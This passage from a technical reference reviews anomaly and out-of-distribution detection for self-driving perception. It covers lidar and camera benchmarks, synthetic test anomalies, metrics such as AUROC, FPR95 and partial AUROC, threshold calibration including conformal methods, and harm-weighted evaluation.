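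Yan and colleagues tested LIDO and five scores that work on the outputs of an ordinary segmentation network. They trained all the methods on known classes only, without artificial anomalies, and did not include the leading methods from STU. To turn each method's scores into decisions, they chose the threshold that caught 95% of the outlier points in the validation scenes and applied it unchanged to the test scenes. The overlap is the number of correctly flagged points divided by the number of points that are outliers, flagged or both.

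| Network and score | AUROC | FPR95 | Average precision | Outlier overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.70% | 32.66% | 4.44% | 1.07% |
| P3Former with RbA | 89.80% | 45.94% | 3.53% | 0.51% |
| Mask4Former with MSP | 79.43% | 98.74% | 10.27% | 0.30% |
| Mask4Former with RbA | 67.91% | 100.00% | 12.57% | 0.32% |
| Mask4Former plus camera, with RbA | 45.43% | 100.00% | 5.79% | 0.21% |

### How the DriveOSS results fit together

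A detector can rank points well and still have an overlap of 1%, because outlier points are so rare. The test frames contain 308 outlier points on average, and a frame from this lidar has roughly 100,000 scored points, judging by STU. Suppose a frame has 300 outlier points and 99,700 ordinary ones. With LIDO's FPR95 of 32.66%, a threshold that catches 285 of the outlier points also flags 32,562 ordinary points. The overlap is then

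$$\frac{285}{300+32{,}562}\approx 0.9\%,$$

and precision is also about 0.9%. The reported overlap of 1.07% is close to this, although the threshold came from other scenes. If the frame had only 300 ordinary points, the detector would flag 98 of them and the overlap would be 285/398, or 72%, with the same AUROC and FPR95. To reach an overlap of 50% in the full frame, it could flag at most 270 ordinary points, a false positive rate of 0.27%.

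Average precision and FPR95 can conflict because they depend on different parts of the ranking. Suppose another detector gives a high score to 45 of the 300 outlier points and 15 ordinary ones, and the same low score to everything else. Precision among the high-scoring points is 75%, so average precision is about $0.15\times75\%+0.85\times0.3\%\approx11.5\%$. But catching 95% of the outlier points means flagging every point in the frame, so FPR95 is 100%. AUROC is about 57%. Mask4Former with RbA has a similar pattern, and its overlap of 0.32% is about what flagging everything would give. Of the five scores on that network, RbA has the highest average precision and the lowest AUROC, while MSP has the reverse.

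LIDO has almost the same FPR95 on both datasets, but its average precision is 27.54% on the STU validation set and 4.44% on DriveOSS, even though outlier points are about seven times as common on DriveOSS. The rarity of outlier points therefore doesn't fully explain low average precision. More of the highest scores on DriveOSS must go to ordinary points, and differences in training data, weather and objects could each contribute.

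RbA's AUROC ranges from 45% to 90% because the networks differ in how often they assign an unfamiliar object to none of the known classes. With P3Former, RbA is by far the best of the five scores, while MSP reaches only 26.35%, meaning that it usually gives outliers lower anomaly scores than ordinary points. With the LCPS-lidar network, MSP reaches 78.76% and RbA only 50.65%. As in the ImageNet tests, how well a score performs depends on the network it is used with.

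The ranking of combinations carries over well to new places. Across the 26 combinations that Yan and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between AUROC on the validation and test scenes is 0.93, by this reference's calculation. The two sets share a sensor, a labelling rule and five conditions, so this transfer is much easier than the one from photographs to roads.

### What cameras add

Two of the networks in DriveOSS, Mask4Former and LCPS, have versions that add a camera. For Mask4Former, the camera raised accuracy on known classes from 34.98% to 48.44% in the normal validation scenes, but lowered it from 31.11% to 28.46% in the test scenes with outliers. Its AUROC and average precision for outliers fell with all five scores. For LCPS, the camera improved outlier detection with Max-Logit, energy and RbA, but slightly lowered AUROC with MSP and entropy. A network that learns to recognise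 known classes from images does not necessarily learn features that distinguish unknown objects. The test is limited because both camera versions use only the front image, while the lidar covers all directions.

ReinSeg adds images from all eight STU cameras to LIDO and raises its average precision from 27.54% to 35.67%. Most of this gain did not require images. Zhang and colleagues reached 32.99% without them by adapting the lidar part to STU and training the same additional layers, so the images added 2.7 points.

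### Single scans and one type of sensor

All of these methods except the detector by Jiang and colleagues score one scan at a time. A vehicle gets ten or more scans a second and can combine them as it approaches an object. Adding earlier scans raised the average precision of the reconstruction part of Jiang and colleagues' detector from 76.10% to 83.59%, so single-scan results may understate what a vehicle could achieve.

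The DriveOSS results combine all five conditions, but 77% of the outlier points in the test set come from clear scenes. Night, cloud, rain and snow have two test sequences each, too few to show how well a detector performs in any of them. Both datasets also use the same lidar model, so they can't show how well detectors would work with a coarser one. With 32 beams over the same vertical angle, the gaps between beams would be about 25 cm at 10 metres, and only one or two beams would hit the bucket even at that distance.

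## Synthetic anomalies as test material

A tester who wants to know how well a detector works with a 32-beam lidar, or whether it detects a sofa on a foggy road, can search for suitable recordings or create the anomaly artificially. Real anomalies are rare, dangerous to place on open roads, and have to be outlined by hand. Chan and colleagues had at least three people review every labelled image in their two datasets. A program can usually outline artificial anomalies.

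Testers have four main ways to make test material. They can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another, which often gives it the wrong size, lighting or edges. They can use an image generator to paint the object into the scene, which blends it in better, but the result may not be the object they asked for. They can produce the whole scene in a simulator, so that the object matches the road, but neither looks quite like a real camera image. Or they can add noise, blur or artificial weather without changing the objects in the scene, but these effects may not affect a model as real weather does.

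Detectors might rank in the right order even on synthetic images that look wrong to a person. Chan and colleagues dismissed the synthetic images in earlier road benchmarks as unrealistic and unrepresentative, but those flaws alone don't make the tests invalid.

### Pasted objects in Fishyscapes

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct comparison, scoring the same methods on pasted and real anomalies. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes images with pasted objects such as cats, sofas and aeroplanes. A program chose their sizes and positions at random, but put mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds more often in the upper half. Fishyscapes Lost and Found shows real lost cargo on real roads, and Blum and colleagues included it partly to expose methods that detect the editing instead of the anomaly.

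A third set, Fishyscapes Web, uses objects from the internet and gets new ones every three months. The table shows average precision on all three sets. The three "learned density" rows give results for versions of embedding density.

| Method | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned density, minimum over layers | 62.1% | 78.9% | 41.9% | 4.3% |
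| Learned density, weighted layers | 57.2% | 73.2% | 40.4% | 4.7% |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 48.7% | 52.1% | 54.7% | 9.8% |
| Extra class for unlabelled regions | 45.0% | 52.9% | 56.8% | 10.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44.0% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 3.5% |
| Learned density, one layer | 40.9% | 61.2% | 30.4% | 3.0% |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | 31.3% | 27.7% | 43.6% | 34.3% |
| Training for high entropy | 27.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% | 1.7% |
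| Nearest neighbours, by class | 15.8% | 20.4% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4% | 23.6% | 23.8% | 2.9% |
| MSP | 12.9% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Random scores | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

Ten of the eleven methods did better on the pasted objects in Static than on the real ones in Lost and Found, most of them by a wide margin. Object size explains part of the gap, because the average precision of random scores equals the share of anomalous pixels, which is about eight times as high in Static. Blum and colleagues also point out that Lost and Found shows small residential streets, industrial areas and parking lots, which look unlike Cityscapes.

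The rank correlation between results on Static and Lost and Found is 0.65, by this reference's calculation. The weak methods account for most of the agreement, as they do between the near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet. Among the seven best methods on Static, the correlation is −0.11. A developer who picked the best method on Static would have chosen one that scored 4.3% on the real objects in Lost and Found, while Dirichlet DeepLab, seventh on Static, scored 34.3%.

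Results on the two versions of Fishyscapes Web suggest that some methods responded to the pasting itself. Between March and June, Blum and colleagues improved the editing by adding blur and glow effects and changing how they adjusted the colours. All five methods that compare features with the training data then did worse, and the three of these that use learned density lost about half their average precision. The other six methods did as well as before or better. The objects changed too, but it is hard to see why new objects would hurt only one family of methods. The rank correlation with Lost and Found rose from 0.51 in March to 0.69 in June. With eleven methods that increase could be chance, although one would expect it from better editing.

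Newer detectors score much higher on real objects, but their rankings on Static and Lost and Found still differ. In *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024) tested three recent methods, each with several kinds of training data. Across the 11 combinations of method and training data with average precision reported for both sets, the rank correlation between the sets is 0.38 (calculated for this reference). Versions of RPL took the top three places on Static, while versions of RbA took the top two on Lost and Found.

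### Objects painted in by image generators

De Jorge and colleagues built a tool called POC to insert more convincing objects. A segmentation model finds the road, and POC picks a random region on it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then fills the region according to a prompt such as "a good photo of a sheep". The segmentation model outlines the new object, and POC blends it into the original image, which removes most accidental changes to things like lane markings. If the segmentation model can't find the object, POC rejects the image.

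Some check of this kind is necessary. When Ilyas and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to replace known objects with unusual ones, it sometimes generated another version of the original. This happened with 1,307 cars, which would have been labelled "anomaly" without a check. It also sometimes added no object at all to empty stretches of road. But a check by another model could also remove good images of objects that are hard to see. The model might reject an image of a thin grey chain on grey asphalt for the same reason that a vehicle's detector would miss the chain, and the remaining test would be too easy.

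Generated objects allow comparisons that would be very hard to stage. De Jorge and colleagues inserted the same 25 kinds of object into Cityscapes images, Indian street scenes and images taken at night or in bad weather. Mask2Anomaly, which was trained with pasted objects, had an average precision of 93.9% on the Cityscapes images, 85.5% on the Indian scenes and 72.8% on the night and bad-weather images. The backgrounds must account for most of that decline, since the kinds of object stayed the same.

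*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) checked generated anomalies against real ones with 40 segmentation networks, all trained on Cityscapes. The researchers generated 23,040 images with objects such as bathtubs and zebras, and selected 656 of the most realistic by hand. For several metrics, results on the selected images correlated at about 0.8 with results on RoadAnomaly21, and the correlation was weaker when all the generated images were used. The networks responded to cars inserted in the same way much as they did to real cars, which suggests that the insertion itself did not cause the high anomaly scores.

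These 40 networks range from small, older designs to large, recent ones, and a better network will tend to do better on both tests. All of them used the same two anomaly scores. The correlation therefore supports using generated images to choose a network, but it provides little evidence for using them to choose the best anomaly score for a given network.

The same 656 images became part of the BRAVO challenge, which Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) describe in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*. Across the submissions, results on these images had a correlation of 0.69 with results on real anomalies and 0.74 with results on real night scenes, even though the challenge did not measure anomaly detection on the night scenes. The correlation with night scenes was probably higher because the score for the generated images combines anomaly detection with accuracy and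 confidence on the known classes.

The winning team's seven models show how much this combination matters. Six used a linear output layer and ranked in the same order on the generated and real anomalies. The seventh used a Mask2Former output stage and came first on the real anomalies, with 94.4, but sixth on the generated ones, with 64.3. Its anomaly detection, averaged over both sets, was the best of the seven. Poor confidence estimates on ordinary pixels probably lowered its combined score, so a benchmark should report anomaly detection separately.

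### Inpainted objects as training material

Generated anomalies can also serve as training examples, and whether the training transfers can then be tested on real images. Ilyas and colleagues trained a detector on inpainted obstacles, and it found 65% of the real objects in Lost and Found, with 2,565 false alarms. An ordinary detector, with every box counted as a possible unknown object, found 29%, with 3,932 false alarms. On RoadAnomaly21, training on the inpainted examples lowered the share of objects found from 61% to 57% but cut false alarms from 6,772 to 1,222.

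Twenty of the 90 kinds of generated object also occur in the test sets, which could have inflated these results. To check, Ilyas and colleagues removed those 20 kinds and retrained the detectors. For one detector, average precision fell by at most 1.5 points on any test set. For another, Grounding DINO, it fell by 3.6 points on Lost and Found, but it fell slightly more, by 4.1 points, when they instead removed 20 kinds that do not occur in the test sets. The variety of the training objects seems to matter more than whether they match the test objects.

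Synthetic images that are useful for training are not necessarily good for testing. When Loiseau and colleagues trained RbA on their generated objects, its area under the precision–recall curve on RoadAnomaly21 rose from 78.4% to 84.9% with the hand-picked images and to 84.8% with all of them. Training on crudely pasted objects raised it to 85.3%. Realism therefore made almost no difference to training, although it did improve the agreement between tests on generated images and tests on real ones.

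A test made with the same generator as the training data can hide a loss in performance on other benchmarks. De Jorge and colleagues trained RPL on pasted objects and, in a separate run, on inpainted objects of the same classes. Training with inpainted objects gave higher average precision on the team's own inpainted Cityscapes test (94.3% versus 88.4%) and on Fishyscapes Lost and Found (69.2% versus 58.4%), but lower average precision on RoadAnomaly21 (68.0% versus 78.3%).

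### Simulated scenes in AnoVox

In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) both trained and tested their detectors on simulated images. They used a 1,850-frame version of AnoVox, a dataset made with the CARLA driving simulator. This version covers ten road scenes, and about 15% of its frames contain an anomaly. The eight methods tested are best known from industrial inspection, where they learn what normal products look like and flag anything else.

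Most of the methods separated anomalous frames from normal ones very well, but few could also locate the anomaly. With a DeiT-Small network, Dinomaly had an image-level AUROC of 1.00 and a pixel-level average precision of 0.66. PatchCore's image-level AUROC was almost the same, at 0.99, but its pixel-level average precision was only 0.02. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this low precision to PatchCore storing image patches without their positions. Given the low precision, it is unclear whether PatchCore picked out the right frames because of the anomaly or something else in them.

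Even Dinomaly tended to miss very small or distant objects, and its anomaly maps could be wrong on bends. These weaknesses are useful to know about because they would probably persist on a real road. The study also compares speed and memory use fairly, since these depend little on whether the images are real.

Genilotti and colleagues conclude that these methods transfer successfully to road scenes, but their study includes no real images. The simulator supplied both the normal training frames and the test frames, so the detectors were never tested on an unfamiliar camera or road surface. Embedding density, which also learns normal appearance, did hardly better than random scores on the unfamiliar surfaces of RoadObstacle21. The study's anomalous frames, about 270, come from at most ten scenes, so many of them must show the same encounter.

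### Objects inserted into lidar scans

The real lidar datasets STU and DriveOSS both use a 128-beam sensor. Mosco and colleagues also wanted to test coarser sensors, so they inserted 3D models of objects into real scans from three driving datasets.

| Dataset | Beams | Scans | Inserted objects, single version | Inserted objects, multi version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-OoD | 32 | 6,019 | 2,398 | 7,268 |
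| SemanticPOSS-OoD | 40 | 500 | 196 | 586 |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | 64 | 4,071 | 1,634 | 4,894 |

In the single version, about 40% of the scans contain one object each, always on the road. In the multi version, about 60% of the scans contain objects, which can also be on pavements and in parking areas.

A program scales and rotates each model and places it on a flat surface. It then projects the combined scene onto the sensor's grid of beam directions and converts the result back to 3D points, so the object gets points only where the lidar's beams would have sampled it. The program uses the formula given earlier to calculate each reflection's brightness from the material, angle and distance, then adjusts the brightness to match the rest of the scan and adds a little noise.

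Yan and colleagues, who made DriveOSS, object that insertion can't fully reproduce how materials reflect, how objects hide one another, or the noise and sampling pattern of a real sensor. They have an interest in showing that real data is better, but their point about materials is sound. The brightness formula describes matt surfaces, which scatter light in all directions, so it doesn't fit a polished metal chain or a reflective sign. A real lidar may get no return from parts of such objects. The inserted objects are therefore better suited to studying the effect of beam spacing than to estimating how often a lidar would miss a particular chain.

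### Artificial corruption and real weather

Corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog are easy to produce because a short program can apply them to any image. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tests whether they predict performance in real weather. It measures the accuracy of segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, both on 15 artificial corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

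| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude from the first row that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones when comparing models, although they note that some individual corruptions are not. The result for night is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The fog result is more worrying for vehicle testing, because artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

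In BRAVO, model performance on real rain correlated more strongly with performance on artificial light flares (0.94) than with performance on artificial raindrops on the lens (0.80). This suggests that much of the correlation reflects models' general robustness rather than how closely the artificial weather resembles real weather.

Clean images are a useful baseline for judging synthetic ones. Across the 40 networks that Loiseau and colleagues tested, accuracy on ordinary Cityscapes images correlated at 0.78 with accuracy in real fog. With the usual kind of artificial fog, the correlation was only 0.70, so adding the fog made the test worse at predicting real performance. A physics-based fog simulator reached 0.82, and scenes from a large image generator reached 0.89. For night scenes, generated images reached 0.85, more than twice the figure for clean images.

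These weather studies all compare how accurately models recognise known classes. They don't show whether an OOD detector would raise an alarm in fog, or how dense real fog can get before a model's error rate becomes unacceptable. Image generators can also depict conditions for which few real photographs exist, such as the flooded streets generated by Loiseau and colleagues. Without photographs of real floods for comparison, nobody can tell how well such images predict performance.

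### Criteria for accepting a synthetic test

A synthetic test should rank detectors in the same order as real anomalies do. The comparison should cover only detectors a developer would consider, because including very weak ones raises the correlation between the two rankings without helping the developer choose. The synthetic test should also predict the real ranking better than a simpler substitute, such as clean images or an unrelated corruption. Fishyscapes Static helps rule out poor detectors, but it fails to identify the best one.

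Generated anomalies can rank detectors correctly and still greatly understate how often they miss real hazards. For example, three detectors might miss 5%, 10% and 20% of generated ladders but 30%, 50% and 80% of real ones. To check the miss rates, a tester could film a real ladder at several distances, film the same road empty, and insert a generated ladder of the same size at the same places in the empty footage. If the inserted ladders are a valid substitute, a detector should miss about as many of them as real ones at the same alarm threshold. This check still requires some real recordings, and agreement on ladders in daylight wouldn't guarantee agreement on chains at night.

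The editing should leave no traces that a detector can use. One test is to insert known objects, such as cars, and train a separate classifier to tell the inserted cars from untouched ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the insertion has left traces. Even if it doesn't, subtler traces might remain, so simple statistics such as smoothness are also worth checking.

Every synthetic test needs a control that went through the same editing but contains nothing unusual. De Jorge and colleagues added generated cars and people to their test sets as such controls. If a detector flags 90% of inserted sofas and only 5% of untouched cars, but also flags 60% of inserted cars, much of its success probably comes from detecting the editing. For a chain across a road, the control could be a strip of the same asphalt, cut out and pasted back. For lidar, a tester could replace the points of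 a real car with a model of a car. For a corrupted image, the control is the same image without the corruption.

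## From a ranking score to an alarm threshold

A tester who compares misses on real and inserted ladders has to fix an alarm threshold first, and so does anyone who puts a detector in a vehicle. AUROC lets researchers postpone that choice. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, it is also an average:

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1\text{TPR}(f)\,df,$$

where $\text{TPR}(f)$ is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches when its threshold flags a share $f$ of the ID inputs. Every false alarm rate from 0 to 100% has the same weight, so half of the average comes from thresholds that would flag more than half of all ordinary frames. A vehicle uses one threshold, and its engineers fix it before anyone knows what the next anomaly will be.

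FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, which is set using the positive class. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, treats OOD as positive, so its threshold comes from the test anomalies, and no deployed system has a sample of the anomalies it will meet. *DAVIS* (2026) treats ID as positive and sets the threshold from ordinary inputs, which a manufacturer has.

### Two OOD sets and one threshold

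Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for ordinary inputs, 2.4 for far-OOD inputs and 1.0 for near-OOD inputs. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.4}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx95.5\%\ \text{(far)},\qquad \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.0}{\sqrt2}\right)\approx76\%\ \text{(near)}.$$

These values are close to what ASH, the best post-hoc method, achieved on ImageNet-1K. The table shows what the detector does at four thresholds.

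| Aim of the threshold | Threshold | Ordinary inputs flagged | Far-OOD caught | Near-OOD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of far-OOD | 0.755 | 22.5% | 95% | 60% |
| Catch 95% of near-OOD | −0.645 | 74% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Flag 5% of ordinary inputs | 1.645 | 5% | 77.5% | 26% |
| Flag 0.1% of ordinary inputs | 3.09 | 0.1% | 25% | 1.8% |

A benchmark would report an FPR95 of 22.5% for the far set and 74% for the near set, but each figure is measured at a different threshold, and a vehicle can't use both. With the far-OOD threshold, the detector would miss 40% of near-OOD inputs. Even at the threshold in the last row, it would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average at ten frames a second, while missing three quarters of the far-OOD inputs and nearly all the near-OOD ones. These rates are for single frames, and a vehicle usually gets several chances to detect the same object.

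In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise benchmarks for allowing a different threshold for each OOD dataset. They tested ODIN, an older detector based on softmax probabilities, on a network trained on CIFAR-10. With a single threshold that flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from a small version of ImageNet, 11.4% of the LSUN scenes and 50.9% of the SVHN house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, even though it missed about half of them at this threshold.

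### Equal AUROC and partial AUROC

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently at the low false alarm rates a vehicle needs. Suppose detector A gives 60% of the anomalies higher scores than any ordinary input, but scores the other 40% like ordinary inputs. Detector B scores all the anomalies like the most unusual 40% of ordinary inputs.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
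| AUROC | 80% | 80% |
| FPR95, OOD positive | 87.5% | 38% |
| Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% false alarms | 62% | 12.5% |

FPR95 favours B, because A can't catch its last few anomalies without flagging almost everything. At 1% false alarms, B is nearly useless.

Partial AUROC, in the last row, averages only over false alarm rates up to a limit $\alpha$:

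$$\text{pAUROC}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha\text{TPR}(f)\,df.$$

*Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (2020) reports on a contest for detecting faulty machines by their sound, which used a limit of 10% on the false-alert rate. The paper compares a system with frequent false alerts to the boy who cried wolf. A road benchmark would need a much lower limit because a vehicle's camera records so many frames.

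On a small rover, two monitors with nearly equal AUROCs caught very different shares of failures. *MarMot* (2023) tested monitors that alter the camera image and check how the driving network's output changes. It set each monitor's threshold 10% above its highest score in seven ordinary laps of one track. On a second track, it then corrupted the images with noise, blur or artificial fog until the rover left the track. The monitor that blurs the image had an AUROC of 77.5% and caught 12% of these 52 runs, while the one that mirrors it had 77.6% and caught 65%. The mirroring monitor also raised three false alarms on ordinary laps of the second track, and the blurring monitor raised none. Another monitor, based on random dropout in the network, had an AUROC of 73.5% and caught none of the runs.

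On average, though, AUROC may be a reasonable guide. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) compared performance measures using four classic anomaly detectors on tabular datasets, and most measures ranked the four in the same order. Choosing a detector and its settings by AUROC lost an average of 2.4% of the best achievable detection rate at 1% false alarms. Choosing by partial AUROC up to 5% false alarms reduced that loss to 0.9%.

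Škvára and colleagues were more worried to find that measures relying on labelled anomalies were uninformative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differed in kind from those in the final test. Partial AUROC measured on generated sofas therefore has the same weakness as ordinary AUROC if the next hazard is a chain.

### How thresholds move between calibration and use

A threshold that works on the test data can fail on the road because the scores of ordinary inputs change. In the example with normal distributions, suppose dusk raises every score by 0.5. The threshold of 1.645 would then flag 12.6% of ordinary inputs instead of 5%. If a different camera lowered every score by 0.5, false alarms would fall to 1.6%, but the detector would catch only 60% of far-OOD inputs and 12.6% of near-OOD ones. AUROC would be the same in all three cases if the ordinary and anomalous test images in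 each case were taken under the same conditions.

A threshold can give more false alarms than intended even when the place and weather stay the same. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data to give 10% false alarms in 96 settings with images, text and documents. On ordinary test data, these thresholds gave 19.4% on average, while thresholds set on held-out test data gave 10.0%. Correcting only the average of the features did not help, because their spread differed between training and test data. A manufacturer should therefore at least set thresholds on recordings that the network has not trained on.

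Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of darkness on an ordinary object detector. They chose a confidence threshold at which the detector missed no more than 20% of known objects on clear days. At night, it missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. Separate thresholds for night images restored the 20% limit, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

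This is a threshold for known objects, not an OOD score, but a drop in confidence can affect both. If darkness makes a network less confident, an object detector discards more real objects, and a confidence-based anomaly detector flags more ordinary ones. Two studies of road anomalies describe such false alarms. *ATTA* (2023) reports that earlier detectors often mistook changes in weather, lighting or camera position for anomalies. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025), all the methods shown were trained on German roads and produced many false alarms on Indian ones, and more at night. These results come from example images, not measured rates.

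Small changes in the environment may not cause false alarms. Most of the rover's monitors raised none on either track, although the second had broken lines and an extra line that the first lacked. But both tracks were in the same room, and the thresholds were so high that many monitors missed most of the failures.

### Metrics that take the threshold into account

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues want a detector to have a wide range of usable thresholds, so that a small error in setting the threshold does little harm. They propose a metric called the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. AUTC is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. Lower values are better, and a perfect detector that gives every ID input a score of 0 and every OOD input a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0.

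The formula reduces to something simpler. The area under the false alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score, so

$$\text{AUTC}=\tfrac12\big(1-(\bar S_{\text{OOD}}-\bar S_{\text{ID}})\big).$$

AUTC thus depends only on the difference between the average ID and OOD scores. A detector that gives every ID input 0.50 and every OOD input 0.51 separates them perfectly but has an AUTC of 0.495, about as bad as guessing. If another detector gives every ID input 0, four fifths of the OOD inputs 1 and the remaining fifth 0, its AUTC is 0.10, although no threshold can catch that last fifth without flagging everything. The first detector may well be fragile, but stretching its scores would improve its AUTC without changing any decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and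 gives misses and false alarms equal weight.

Their own results include a case where AUTC ranks the worse detector higher. They compared ODIN with SNGP, which judges how far an image lies from the training data. On the small version of ImageNet, SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, at 26.4% against 33.6%, but with 5% false alarms it missed 14.1% of the out-of-distribution images, while ODIN missed 4.3%. AUROC ranked the two correctly, at 97.4% for SNGP and 99.1% for ODIN.

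A later study of arc welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), also states that the choice of threshold is critical in real applications. It notes that AUTC ignores whether the model classifies ID inputs correctly, so the metric does not measure failure detection.

The advice published with AUTC is probably more useful than the metric. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing one threshold from ID data, or from OOD data that the final test does not use, then reporting both error rates at that threshold for every OOD set. Yan and colleagues chose their DriveOSS thresholds this way, which revealed the gap between AUROC and outlier overlap.

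### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold from ordinary inputs with a guarantee about false alarms. One scores $n$ held-out ID inputs, sorts the scores and takes as the threshold the one at position

$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable false alarm rate. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies this rule to a robot's OOD threshold. With 999 scores and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score.

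The guarantee requires the new input to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs, which means that every order of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and only 50 of those are above the threshold. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, for any network and any scoring method.

That 5% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a company has only one such set, and its false alarm rate may be higher. The rate for a particular set follows a Beta distribution. With a 5% target, it lies between about 2% and 10% in 95% of cases for 99 calibration inputs, and between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 999. Bates and colleagues derive stricter thresholds that keep the false alarm rate within the target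 for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply the same correction to AUROC and FPR95, so that a benchmark result is unlikely to be too optimistic because of the sample.

Neither correction helps if driving conditions change. Night frames are not exchangeable with daytime ones, and 999 frames from one sunny drive are so alike that they provide little information about the next drive. Taylor and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each kind of weather, which restores the guarantee for that weather. But the vehicle then has to recognise the weather correctly, and their camera-based estimators could not reliably identify fog.

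Conformal calibration guarantees nothing about misses on unknown anomalies, because the calculation uses no anomalies. A detector that scores inputs at random would keep its false alarms at 5% and miss 95% of all anomalies. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) states that ID data is enough to set a false alarm rate, but that trading false alarms against misses requires OOD data. Taylor and colleagues could limit misses because they had labelled examples of the known objects. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) derives a limit on missed faults for a robot, but it relies on sample runs that contain such faults. A representative sample of unanticipated objects is impossible to collect. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that in some settings no method can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably, though the proofs' conditions may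 not hold in every practical case.

A vehicle could instead adjust its threshold while driving. But if scores rise in a new city, the cause could be unfamiliar buildings or more anomalies, and without labels the two can look identical. Balachandran calculates that if 5% of inputs are anomalies, a method that keeps false alarms at 10% despite such changes can, in the worst case, catch no more than 69% of the anomalies. By the same formula, a limit of 1% false alarms would lower that to 17%. Detectors that also collect their own examples of anomalies can do even worse. When anomalies were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the collected examples were ordinary inputs, and AUROC fell by an average of 16 points.

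Human labels can resolve the ambiguity. *ASAT* (2025) describes a detector that sends some inputs to people for labeling during use and adjusts both its score and its threshold, with a guarantee on false alarms. The guarantee assumes that the distribution of OOD inputs stays the same, and the method is designed for new classes, not for changes in properties such as noise or resolution.

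## Metrics that weight a miss by its danger

Recall at a fixed threshold measures the share of anomalies that a detector finds. Like AUROC and average precision, it gives the same weight to missing a plastic bag on the verge as to missing a person lying in the lane. A metric meant to reflect hazards has to include the likely consequences of a miss.

### Expected harm

One way to do this is to add up the harm that remains in spite of the detector, over every type of anomaly $k$:

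$$H=\sum_k n_k\,e_k\,m_k\,w_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of times the vehicle encounters the type, $e_k$ is the share of those encounters in which perception makes an error, $m_k$ is the share of these errors that the detector misses, and $w_k$ is the severity of the result.

Suppose a vehicle has 100 encounters with anomalies, and perception errs in all of them. The weights and miss rates below are invented.

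| Type of anomaly | Encounters | Weight | Misses, detector A | Misses, detector B | Harm, A | Harm, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oddity at the roadside | 90 | 0.01 | 2% | 20% | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Debris in the lane | 9 | 1 | 30% | 10% | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Person in an unusual posture in the lane | 1 | 10 | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 4.9 misses | 19 misses | 6.72 | 2.08 |

Detector A has a recall of 95.1% and detector B only 81%, but A leaves more than three times as much harm. About 60% of that harm comes from the single encounter with a person, which hardly affects A's recall.

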